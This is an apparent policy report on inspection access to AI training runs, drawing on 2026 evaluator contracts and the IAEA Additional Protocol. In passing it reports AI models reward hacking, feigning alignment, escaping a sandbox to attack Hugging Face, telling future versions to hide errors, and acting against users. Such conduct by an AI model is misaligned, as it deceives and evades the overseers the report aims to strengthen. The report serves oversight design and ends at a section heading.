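# Access terms for inspecting AI training runs

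## What an agreement to inspect a training run has to settle

Access terms are the clauses of an inspection agreement that set where, when, for how long and on what conditions inspectors may look. Arms control treaties have contained such clauses for decades, but they are new in artificial intelligence, where they apply to the training run, the months-long computing job in which a developer produces an advanced model. Unlike a missile silo, which changes little between visits, a model in training changes by the hour. Nearly everything that matters about it is in computer files, and the developer considers many of them among its most valuable secrets. Negotiators therefore have to decide which stages of the work outsiders may inspect, how much warning they must give, how long they may stay, what they may examine and publish, whom they may question and who pays.

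The host is the party under inspection. It can be the company that trains the model (the host developer) or the government with authority over the company (the host state), and it matters a good deal which of them signs the agreement. The inspectorate is the body that sends the inspectors. It could be an international agency, another state or an independent organisation.

### How a frontier model is made

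A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. The first and usually longest stage is pre-training, in which the model processes a very large body of data, much of it text and code, and predicts each next piece from what came before. After every batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge but does not yet behave like a useful assistant, and it carries out long tasks badly.

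Post-training shapes how the model behaves and what it can do. Much of it is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks in an artificial setting, or environment (a programming problem with automatic tests, say), a grader scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. This can lead to other misbehaviour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, cites experiments in which models that learned to cheat in coding environments went on to commit sabotage and to feign agreement with their training. An inspector who wants to know why a model acts as it does may therefore need to see the environments and the grading rules as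 well as the model.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that engineers can resume after a hardware failure or go back to an earlier version. For an inspector, checkpoints are the closest thing to a fixed record of what the model was like at each stage. Charnock and colleagues, citing work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, report that during one stretch of reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3 model, the rate at which the model remarked in its written reasoning that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20%. Nobody could measure that rise from the final version alone, so a developer that deletes its checkpoints also destroys this sort of evidence.

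Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model inside the company, often begins well before public release. Staff use the new model to write code, run experiments, and train or monitor other models. Agents (models that act on their own over many steps) may have fewer restrictions inside the company than the public version does, and some may be able to reach model weights or launch training runs. The best-known accident of 2026 happened at this stage in July, when OpenAI models in an internal test escaped from their sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

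Until 2026, most outside testing took place shortly before public release, which is the last stage, through an interface that let evaluators send requests to a model and read the answers. Evaluators can learn something about the product this way, but very little about how the company made it or has been using it.

### Treaty, law and contract

The simplest way to arrange an inspection is for the developer to invite an evaluator. The two agree on terms in a voluntary contract, and the evaluator keeps its access for as long as the developer consents or the contract binds the developer to provide it. The evaluator can be a public body. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, test the company's systems.

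A legislature can require inspection whether or not the company agrees to it. US slaughterhouses, for example, may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. None of the following AI provisions places an inspector inside a company while a model trains. Among the measures that Charnock and colleagues list, Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the statute, and California's SB 53 requires them to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to independent outside evaluation of their models, and Article 92 of the EU's AI Act empowers the European Commission to request access to a model to evaluate it.

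Inspection access may become a legal requirement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now wants legislation, and in November he outlined a possible law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One principle is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Anthropic now grants such access voluntarily, and a law of this kind would require both Anthropic and its competitors to do so.

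States can also agree to inspect one another, directly or through an agency. Nuclear inspection is the obvious model. The Additional Protocol of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives its inspectors a right of complementary access to places beyond those open to routine visits. Researchers have drafted treaties for AI, but as far as published sources show, no agreement between states yet contains access terms for training runs. The United States has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes, but a hotline would not give either country access to the other's training runs.

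Only the contracts give working experience of access to training. Some of their lessons would probably carry over to a treaty, such as which records are useful and how long an outsider needs to understand a company's systems, but the clauses themselves are less likely to transfer.

When Anthropic signs a contract with an evaluator, it controls the site it promises to open. A treaty binds states, but the training cluster normally belongs to a company that has not signed it. To carry out a treaty article on access, the host state would need a domestic law that requires its developers to admit foreign inspectors and covers what happens if a developer refuses or moves the run abroad.

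The contracts also let the host pick its inspector. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says outside experts already worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them under voluntary arrangements. A rival state would be very unlikely to accept this. In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA designates the inspectors and needs the host state's consent for each one, so the host can only reject candidates.

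The contracts of 2026 use "employee-like access" as their standard. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see. This is reasonable for an evaluator who has signed a secrecy agreement that a court can enforce and who might have to wait before joining a competitor, but much less so for an inspector who reports to a foreign government with its own AI programme. A treaty would instead have to rely on managed access, which lets inspectors answer their question without seeing protected information. It is far from certain that this is technically possible for every question a treaty might raise about a training run.

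The terms for leaving an agreement are also a problem. Charnock and colleagues discuss exit clauses that would let a developer block publication of an evaluator's findings, though the public would still know that a review took place. Such a clause might be worth accepting in a voluntary scheme because it brings in developers who would otherwise stay out, but in a treaty, the state most likely to use it is one with something to hide.

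### Where the 2026 contracts came from

Two short engagements preceded the standing arrangements. In March 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI.

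In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did, and saw the evaluators as the means of verifying any later promise about pace. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* dates the essay to 12 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would also have independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to Anderson Morris's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*.

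Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the arrangement. On 29 September, the Associated Press reported, technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. In the accord, the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

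Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) made METR's standing access to the company public on 15 October. It also names the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* dates OpenAI's agreements with four assessors to 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

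Two chief executives made much the same promise, and within weeks people were arguing over whether one of them, OpenAI's Altman, had kept it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers say the OpenAI programme falls far short of his pledge. thezvi agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. Anthropic had already said in September that there were no standards for what evaluators should be able to see or how they should report. The critics have a fair case on the ordinary meaning of "employee", but they have no text that defines what the pledge meant by it. Access terms should supply that definition.

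### Seven design questions and the terms they touch

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* is the fullest attempt so far to list what such an agreement must contain. It was published on 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei's essay, and sets out seven questions for a developer and an evaluator to answer before an assessment begins. The table pairs each question with the access terms it concerns.

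| Question in Charnock and colleagues | Options they discuss | Access terms it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems and practices do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions for those agents; model alignment | Stages covered; what inspectors may examine |
| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure; personnel; documents | What inspectors may examine; staff interviews |
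| How long does the assessment last? | Fixed; flexible; continuous | Length of presence |
| When does it take place? | At the developer's discretion; at regular intervals; after set events; unannounced | Notice; frequency of visits |
| What terms govern it? | Access rights; security and handling of information; evaluator independence; legal protections | What the host may withhold; in part, who pays |
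| What does the public learn? | Nothing; that a review occurred; a summary; a detailed report | What inspectors may publish |
| Where do serious concerns go? | No set route; a senior employee; an oversight body such as the board; a government body | None directly |

The paper by Charnock and colleagues doesn't fit a treaty well in several places, mostly because it is written for companies that give access willingly and concentrates on the risks of a company's internal use of AI. It is organised by safety practice, whereas a treaty would probably begin with the stages of development and specify the day on which the right of access starts. The paper does cover stages under model alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), where it recommends evaluation during training, a test of the finished model and monitoring after deployment.

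The paper hardly covers notice as a separate matter. It treats unannounced visits as one option for timing and does not address how many hours of warning would be enough. The amount of warning matters much more to an inspector who has to cross a border than to an evaluator who already has a desk and a company laptop.

Payment is not among the seven questions. The paper discusses the burden on both sides and would rule out payments to evaluators that depend on their findings, but it leaves open who should bear the cost. An agreement also needs to cover escalation, the last row of the table, which access terms do not settle. Escalation concerns what happens after inspectors find a problem. In a treaty, this would mean deciding which governments hear about a suspected breach and what they may do about it.

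### The bargain behind the terms

Every access term balances the inspectors' interest in finding a breach against the host's interest in limiting disruption to its work and exposure of its secrets. A longer stay, a shorter warning or a wider choice of documents usually makes a breach easier to find, but disrupts the host's work more or exposes more of its secrets.

The conflict is sharp because inspectors often need the same information that developers want to protect. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that material a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work would help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially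 sensitive. Two rival states would start with much less common ground than these evaluators and companies, which chose to work together and broadly share an aim.

Some terms, however, improve the inspector's chances without a matching loss to the host, so they are worth looking for first. Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site work can give evaluators deeper access under tighter security, because the company doesn't have to send sensitive files, or the credentials that unlock them, over the internet. Sampling can also help. The training data an evaluator would want to see is sensitive mainly in bulk, so an evaluator may learn a lot from a random sample that is of little use to a competitor.

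An honest host also has something to gain from inspection. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and an outsider who had found the gap in its defences earlier might have prevented some of this. Under a treaty, a state that keeps to a limit benefits when the others know it is complying, because their suspicion could lead them to drop the limit themselves. A cheating host gains nothing from inspection, but it can raise the same objections as an honest one, about trade secrets and lost working days, and an inspector may have no way to tell the two apart. The access terms therefore have to be acceptable to an honest host while making it hard for a dishonest one to use these objections to conceal cheating.

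### The reference run

Terms are easier to compare when applied to one case with fixed dates, so this report uses an invented training run, called the reference run. Its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple and don't describe any real model.

| Day | Event in the reference run (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| 1–90 | Pre-training |
| 91–150 | Post-training, including reinforcement learning |
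| 100 | Internal deployment begins |
| 180 | Public release |

Internal deployment starts ten days into post-training, so staff use the model while its behaviour is still changing. They use it for 80 days before the public can. The last 30 of those days fall between the end of post-training and release, which is roughly when conventional outside testing would take place. Real development is messier because teams restart from old checkpoints, train several versions side by side and keep changing a model after its release.

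Suppose that a treaty caps the computing power a developer may spend on reinforcement learning, and that the host developer exceeds the cap between day 120 and day 130. An inspector who arrives on day 125 can look at the job while it runs. One who arrives on day 140 depends on the logs and checkpoints the host has kept, and has to judge whether they are complete. One who first sees the model on day 180, fifty days after the overrun ended, has a finished product and the host's account of how it was made. Earlier inspections are a greater burden on the host. An inspection on day 125 brings outsiders close to the environments and methods the developer most wants to protect, and may leave engineers idle while the inspectors work. An inspection on day 180 burdens the developer very little.

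## How complementary access works under the IAEA Additional Protocol

The IAEA's rules on complementary access grew out of its failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Iraq had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, a system of material accounts and inspections to check that they keep the promise. Inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, after the Gulf War. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, reports that Iraq had done some of this work at sites the IAEA was already inspecting, in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The safeguards agreement essentially confined inspectors to certain points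 in declared facilities.

That agreement followed a 1971 model, INFCIRC/153. CSSS JMCNS's *A Short History of the NPT Review Process, 1970-2000* (2019) describes the model as a compromise between industrial states that wanted little interference with their nuclear power plants and states that wanted early warning of cheating. Inspectors checked declared material and known plants and did not search for others. Most of their effort therefore went to Canada, West Germany and Japan, which by the 1980s looked less and less likely to build a bomb.

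After Iraq, member states wanted the IAEA to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, meaning that the state had left nothing out and that the material was where the state said it was. The IAEA could do part of this under its existing powers, for example through more routine environmental sampling (testing swabs, soil or water for traces of nuclear work) and earlier delivery of facility designs (Mayhew 2023). The rest needed new legal authority, which each state grants by concluding its own additional protocol. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (IAEA 1997) contains the model text that the Board of Governors, a body of member states, approved on 15 May 1997, and *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (IAEA 1998) contains the corrections of October 1998.

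A state must already have a safeguards agreement before it can sign the protocol, and the two then operate as one agreement. Mohamed ElBaradei, then an assistant director general of the IAEA, called the relationship "symbiotic" and pointed out that the protocol has no clause for settling disputes because the safeguards agreement usually has one.

### What the state declares

Article 2 requires a state to declare much more than its nuclear material. The state must describe the use of every building on each nuclear site and provide a map of the site. It must also report its uranium mines, its larger holdings of raw uranium and thorium, its exports of listed equipment, and the factories that carry out any of 15 specialised activities, such as making rotor tubes for enrichment centrifuges. Finally, it must declare its ten-year plans for the nuclear fuel cycle (the chain of processes from mining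 uranium to treating the waste) and its research on that cycle, even if the research involves no nuclear material.

The duty to declare research is weaker for private work. A state must declare research that it funds, authorises or controls. For other research, it only has to make "every reasonable effort" to do so, and only if the work relates specifically to enrichment, reprocessing spent fuel or certain dangerous wastes.

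The first declaration is due 180 days after the protocol enters into force. Most updates are due by 15 May each year and cover the previous calendar year, while export reports are due every quarter. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) sets out a standard layout for states to follow. The IAEA may ask for clarification of anything relevant to safeguards. Inspectors learn most from a declaration when they can compare it with satellite images and other open sources, or ask an importing state to confirm what another state has reported sending it.

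### Where inspectors may go and what they may do there

Article 5 of the model protocol lists the places a state must open, Article 4 sets the purpose for which the IAEA may go to each, and Article 6 lists what its inspectors may do there. The table compares the three articles in abridged form.

| Place | Purpose of access | Permitted activities | If the state cannot open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a declared nuclear site | To assure the absence of undeclared material and activities | Looking; environmental samples; radiation detectors; seals | No alternative in the text |
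| Declared mines and places with raw uranium or thorium, exempted material or certain wastes | The same | Looking; counting items; measuring and sampling material; radiation detectors; environmental samples; records of quantities, origin and disposition | No alternative in the text |
| Decommissioned facilities | To confirm that they are out of use | The same as on a site | No alternative in the text |
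| Other declared places, such as equipment factories and research laboratories | To resolve a question or an inconsistency | Looking; environmental samples; radiation detectors; production and shipping records | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
| Any other location the IAEA specifies | To resolve a question or an inconsistency | Environmental samples first; looking and radiation detectors only if the samples leave the matter open | Every reasonable effort at adjacent places or by other means |

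The access in the first row closes the gap that Iraq used, since an inspector on a site can now ask to see the building next door. Inspectors' rights become narrower further from declared nuclear material. At a place the state never declared, they take samples first and may look around only if the results don't settle the matter. The IAEA can ask to sample a whole region for traces only after the Board has approved the method. None of the lists includes interviews with staff.

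The IAEA must request access in writing, normally at least 24 hours ahead, and state its reasons and what it plans to do. If the visit concerns a question or an inconsistency, the state first gets a chance to explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Even then, the IAEA may not draw conclusions until it has heard from the state. State officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they don't delay them, and the state can ask for managed access to protect sensitive information.

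Article 10 requires the IAEA to send the state three kinds of report after complementary access. It must report its activities within 60 days of carrying them out. If there was a question to resolve, it must also send the results as soon as possible, and at most 30 days after establishing them. It must report its overall conclusions once a year.

### Why the IAEA may not check everything

Under Article 4, the IAEA "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the expanded declaration. Its inspectors can't visit each declared place in turn or return to a factory on a fixed schedule. They can visit sites and mines selectively, but they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve before they go to most other places. The preamble adds that the frequency and intensity of these activities should be kept to the minimum consistent with the protocol's aims.

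In a routine inspection, inspectors return to declared plants, compare the accounts with the material and look for shortfalls. Complementary access on a site could hardly replace this, since the activities permitted there do not include examining accounts or counting material. Rosenthal and colleagues consider the older agreements effective at deterring states from diverting declared stocks. Those agreements lacked a way to build confidence that no other stocks existed, and the protocol added one. An inspector who is already on a site for a routine inspection can also ask for access to another building there at two hours' notice, which would be impossible without the routine visit.

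An AI agreement that borrowed complementary access would therefore need routine inspections as well. Suppose that states declare 12 large training runs a year and inspectors choose three at random. A host that cheats on one run has a 75% chance of avoiding a visit. An IAEA inspector who misses a nuclear site this year can go next year, when the buildings will probably still be there and may still contain traces of past work. A training run will have ended by then, and unless a routine inspection has already secured its logs and checkpoints, inspectors may have nothing left to examine.

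### What the negotiators traded

The IAEA's secretariat wrote the first draft, and a body of member states known as Committee 24 turned it into the model protocol in four sessions between July 1996 and April 1997. Sixty-one states sent representatives to each of the first three sessions. The January session had 19 daytime and seven evening meetings. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), the second volume of a history of the negotiations, divides the disputes into twelve major issues, including the purpose of access, the notice period, managed access, constitutional limits and what the IAEA must tell the state afterwards.

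States that wanted a stronger inspectorate gave up a good deal to those more concerned about the cost to their industries. The IAEA had once proposed that states report both imports and exports of specialised equipment and that inspectors verify both. Under the Protocol's final text, states regularly report only exports, and inspectors do not systematically verify them. The equipment lists also omit dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. For exports, the negotiating committee reused a list that the IAEA Board had adopted in 1993 for voluntary reporting.

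The states with large nuclear industries accepted access to every building on a site, environmental sampling far from any declared facility, and many new reporting requirements. In return, they secured protection for trade secrets and a requirement that the IAEA maintain a strict confidentiality regime, which its Board reviews.

Constitutional limits were harder to negotiate away, because a government can't promise entry to private premises that its own courts would forbid. This seems to be at least part of the reason that some clauses let a state satisfy the IAEA by other means if it is "unable" to give access. These clauses apply to factories, laboratories and undeclared places, where private owners are most likely to object, but not to declared nuclear sites.

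The negotiators also argued over which states would have to accept these measures. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) had never promised to give up their weapons programmes, as other members had. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the protocol could not have passed unless these five agreed to accept some of its measures. At the Board's meeting in May 1997, China and Russia offered mainly to provide information about their dealings with states that had no nuclear weapons. The French delegate said that his country could "by definition" not be suspected of clandestine activities. The United States offered to apply every provision, with an exclusion for national security.

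This offer probably helped persuade other states to join. Hirsch (2004) cites a Senate committee report that called the American signature a significant factor in the early decisions of many states without nuclear weapons to join. The signature also signalled that the United States would not use the protocol to put those states' industries at a commercial disadvantage.

India, Israel, Pakistan and Cuba had agreements that covered only particular facilities or items, and they maintained that the protocol did not apply to them. India argued that the IAEA was checking a promise that India had never made.

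### Who has accepted the protocol

*Additional Protocol* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2024) lists 143 states with an additional protocol in force by 31 October 2024. Rosenthal and colleagues counted 90 NPT members with one in force in March 2009. Some of the states that matter most to inspectors still had none in force by the 2024 count. Iran signed its protocol in December 2003 but had not brought it into force. Eight states with significant nuclear activities had not begun negotiations: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Syria and Venezuela. Egypt has refused to take on further duties until Israel joins the NPT or agrees to a zone free of nuclear weapons in the region.

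The protocols counted in that total also differ widely in what they oblige states to do. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, neither Russia nor China gives inspectors physical access to any facility under its protocol. The British and French protocols follow the Model Additional Protocol more closely but apply only to activities linked to states that have no nuclear weapons. India's protocol does not provide for complementary access.

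### How the United States made it domestic law

The American protocol covers civilian nuclear activities. The government may exclude the IAEA from activities of "direct national security significance" and from the places and information associated with them, and it decides when to use managed access. Inspections in the United States partly serve to let the IAEA improve techniques that it will use elsewhere. They aren't meant to find out whether the country is secretly building nuclear weapons, since it openly has them.

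The U.S. protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009, almost twelve years after the IAEA Board approved the model. The State Department had sent the text to the president on 30 April 2002 so that he could ask the Senate to approve it, according to the department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002).

The US implementing statute, reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack, allows inspectors access only after the government has issued written notice to the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge of the location. The government must send this notice as soon as possible after the IAEA asks for access. If officials can't deliver it, they may post it prominently at the site. The IAEA therefore deals with the company through the government. When the IAEA gives 24 hours' warning, officials may have less than a day to find the person they need to notify.

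The owner may also refuse access. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects business premises as well as homes against unreasonable searches, so officials without consent generally need a warrant. Inspectors under an AI treaty would face the same obstacle at an American data centre. The implementing law would have to specify in advance which judge hears the application, what the government must show and how quickly the judge must decide. Otherwise a developer could legally keep inspectors out for days while a training run continued.

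The national security exclusion would do more damage in an AI agreement than it does in the Additional Protocol. The IAEA loses little when it can't enter an American weapons laboratory, because the laboratory's purpose is already known. Under a treaty limiting AI training, however, a government could shield a training run from inspection by placing it under a defence contract. Any agreement would probably need some exclusion, since no major power would open its military computing to a rival. Negotiators could narrow it by requiring the host state to declare how much computing capacity it excludes and to keep that amount below a fixed share of the national total.

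### How much of this could carry over to AI

Nuclear safeguards track physical materials. Uranium and plutonium can be weighed but not duplicated, and work with them tends to leave traces that a swab can pick up. A model has none of these properties. If an engineer copies a checkpoint to another data centre, the original remains and no account shows a loss. Most of the activities in Article 6 have no direct equivalent for software, although an inspector could take a digital fingerprint of a checkpoint (a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file) and use it somewhat like a seal. The fingerprint would only cover files that the host had presented.

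Supporters of the analogy can reply that inspectors should account for chips instead of models. Chips are physical and countable, and frontier training needs thousands of them. If the reference run used 20,000 chips throughout its 60 days of post-training, those chips would provide 28.8 million chip-hours (20,000 × 24 × 60). If the declared jobs added up to 26 million, the host would have to explain the other 2.8 million, which could be idle time, failed jobs or undeclared training. This method also partly covers copied checkpoints, because training them further needs chips too.

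Critics can object that inspectors would learn little from chip-hours about what a chip was doing. The same chip may serve customers in the morning and run reinforcement learning in the afternoon. AI chips are in effect dual-use items, which the nuclear negotiators left out of their lists. An AI agreement could probably include similar accounting for chip-hours, but the results would be weaker evidence than a uranium balance, and inspectors would need reliable logs to interpret them.

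A prior declaration would be easier to reproduce. A state could list its large data centres, the chips in each and the training runs it expects, in roughly the general terms that Article 2 allows. But the nuclear timetable is too slow for training runs. The reference run takes 180 days from the start of pre-training to public release, which is as long as a state has to submit its first declaration under the protocol. A run that began on 1 January might not be declared until the annual update due on 15 May of the following year, more than ten months after release. An inspectorate that visited on day 125 and had 60 days to report its activities could wait until day 185, five days after release. An AI agreement would need declarations before a run starts and at set points during it, such as the beginning of post-training.

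Developers would object that plans change weekly and that an early declaration gives competitors information. These objections are reasonable if developers must declare detailed plans, but much less so if they only have to give notice that a run above a certain size is about to begin.

Inspectors also need outside information to check a declaration against. Satellite images, electricity use and chip sales could reveal a large undeclared data centre, which is close to what complementary access is for. They would be very unlikely to reveal that a declared cluster had exceeded a cap on reinforcement learning between day 120 and day 130, because nothing visible outside the building would have to change. If inspectors had to wait until a question or inconsistency arose, they would probably never go in, so this kind of breach calls for routine access to logs.

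The protocol binds a state, and an AI treaty could do the same. The American statute shows that a government can pass a duty of access on to private owners. But copying the nuclear text would work poorly, because it puts private research under the weaker duty to declare and lets a state offer other means in place of access to those locations. This was tolerable in nuclear energy, where governments fund or control so much of the work, but most frontier AI research is private. A treaty would have to put company training clusters under the strongest class of access, which the protocol applies to declared nuclear sites. States would also need their domestic laws ready before the treaty took effect, because a delay like the American one, from 1997 to 2009, would span many generations of models.

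The protocol's unequal bargain is the hardest part to transfer to AI. The IAEA has its widest powers in states that have already renounced nuclear weapons, while the leading nuclear powers chose how much to accept. An AI agreement would most need to cover training runs in the United States and China. Under the nuclear protocol, the United States has a national security exclusion and China admits no inspectors. Neither has made a promise about AI training comparable to the one that states without nuclear weapons made under the NPT. India's objection of 1997 also applies to AI, because inspectors have no promise to verify until states agree on a limit. The missile treaties that Washington and Moscow concluded from the late 1980s may be a better precedent for inspections between equals, because each side sent inspectors to the other's bases under the same rules.

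## Which stages of development the agreement covers

Which stages inspectors need to see depends largely on what the agreement limits. If two states cap only the computing power used for pre-training, their inspectors have little reason to look at anything later. A cap on reinforcement learning, or a rule about how models may behave inside the company, mostly concerns events after pre-training.

Three clauses determine which stages the agreement covers. The start clause specifies the event that gives inspectors the right of access. The scope clause lists the activities they may inspect while that right lasts, and the end clause specifies the event that ends it. Other terms let the host withhold some records, even records of covered activities.

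### Run, model, facility or developer

The clauses must also define what they apply to. A cap on computing power would most naturally apply to each training run, because the host can state how much computing a run has used, but the host also decides what counts as one run. If an engineer stops a job and later starts another from its last checkpoint, nothing in the hardware shows whether the two jobs belong to the same run.

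If the agreement covers a model, it continues to apply to the weights after training, when the model is in use. Developers alter their models all the time, so negotiators then have to decide when an altered copy becomes a different model.

A data centre is easier to find than a file, and inspectors who can enter one may discover jobs that the host never declared. The host can avoid this by training elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several modest sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, could carry out a large run together. Inspectors might therefore have to watch even fairly small data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to work better than looking for secret buildings.

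An agreement that covers the whole developer includes things that aren't part of any single run, such as the software a company uses to monitor its agents. This is the most intrusive choice, and a state could still avoid it by giving the work to a new company or a government laboratory.

A treaty would probably need to define its coverage by model for any rules on behaviour, and by chip to deal with undeclared training. The 2026 contracts do not need coverage by chip, because their evaluators examine work that the developer has agreed to show them.

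### What starts the coverage

The simplest trigger for access is an amount of computing. Scher and Thiergart base one of their main examples on a threshold for training, mainly pre-training, partly because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for the model's risk and partly because existing policy already uses such thresholds. They add that later agreements may have to look at post-training or at inference (running a trained model). The trigger should count the computing the host plans to use as well as what it has already used. Otherwise inspectors would gain access only when a run crossed the threshold, and would miss everything before that.

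A trigger could also be based on what the model can do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of capability. They would measure capability with tests including perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. Capability is closer to what people worry about than a count of chip-hours. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores, and that the score doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, because the figures come from the company's own code. Two rival states would need a trigger that both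 can measure, so the amount of computing is probably the better choice for now.

A calendar date would be a poor way to set when access begins, because training can be delayed. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. If an agreement had opened access on the planned date, inspectors could have used up six weeks of their time before the run started.

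### The case for going beyond pre-training

Pre-training is usually the longest stage, so an agreement that covers only pre-training can look more complete than it is. In the reference run, it would cover 90 of the 150 training days (60%), but none of the 80 days when staff use the model before the public can. The breach of the cap on reinforcement learning, between day 120 and day 130, would fall entirely outside the agreement.

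| Coverage in the reference run (invented figures) | Training days covered | Days of internal use before release covered | Breach on days 120–130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 90 of 150 | 0 of 80 | Outside |
| All training | 150 of 150 | 50 of 80 | Inside |
| End of training to release | 0 of 150 | 30 of 80 | Outside |
| Start of pre-training to release | 150 of 150 | 80 of 80 | Inside |

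The gap matters because developers' own findings suggest that a good deal goes wrong after pre-training. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had begun to leave instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and rule-breaking from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a configuration error in its reinforcement learning, which made the reward depend partly on what the model wrote in its private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Such an error pushes a model towards reasoning that earns a good score, so people who read that reasoning to find out what the model is doing may learn less.

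METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, studied AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had deployed internally. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Decoder does not say how many of the models were still in post-training. But staff can hardly use a model as an agent before pre-training ends, so a clause limited to pre-training would very likely have left out all 44 incidents.

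The Hugging Face incident began on 9 July 2026, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first bad behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. A test shortly before public release would have come too late for the prototype, and would not have happened at all if OpenAI had no plans to release it.

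A scope clause should name internal testing separately, because the incident arose in a test and drafters could easily exclude the next one by accident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the company's work into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Research includes training and testing models in closed environments, and internal deployment begins when employees use a model for practical work. Under those definitions, a clause that covered only "training and internal deployment" might not cover an evaluation. Charnock and colleagues avoid the problem by counting internal testing as internal use. They also list incidents at Anthropic and Meta that arose during cybersecurity tests, so such incidents aren't limited to one company.

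Tests can also miss failures that appear in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. Limited internal use exposed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, and restored limited access after strengthening its safeguards. An opponent of inspection could fairly point out that OpenAI found these failures without outside help, but it did so because it was watching that deployment closely. The slow discovery in the Hugging Face case shows that a developer can't always count on noticing failures.

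### Why a test of the final checkpoint comes too late

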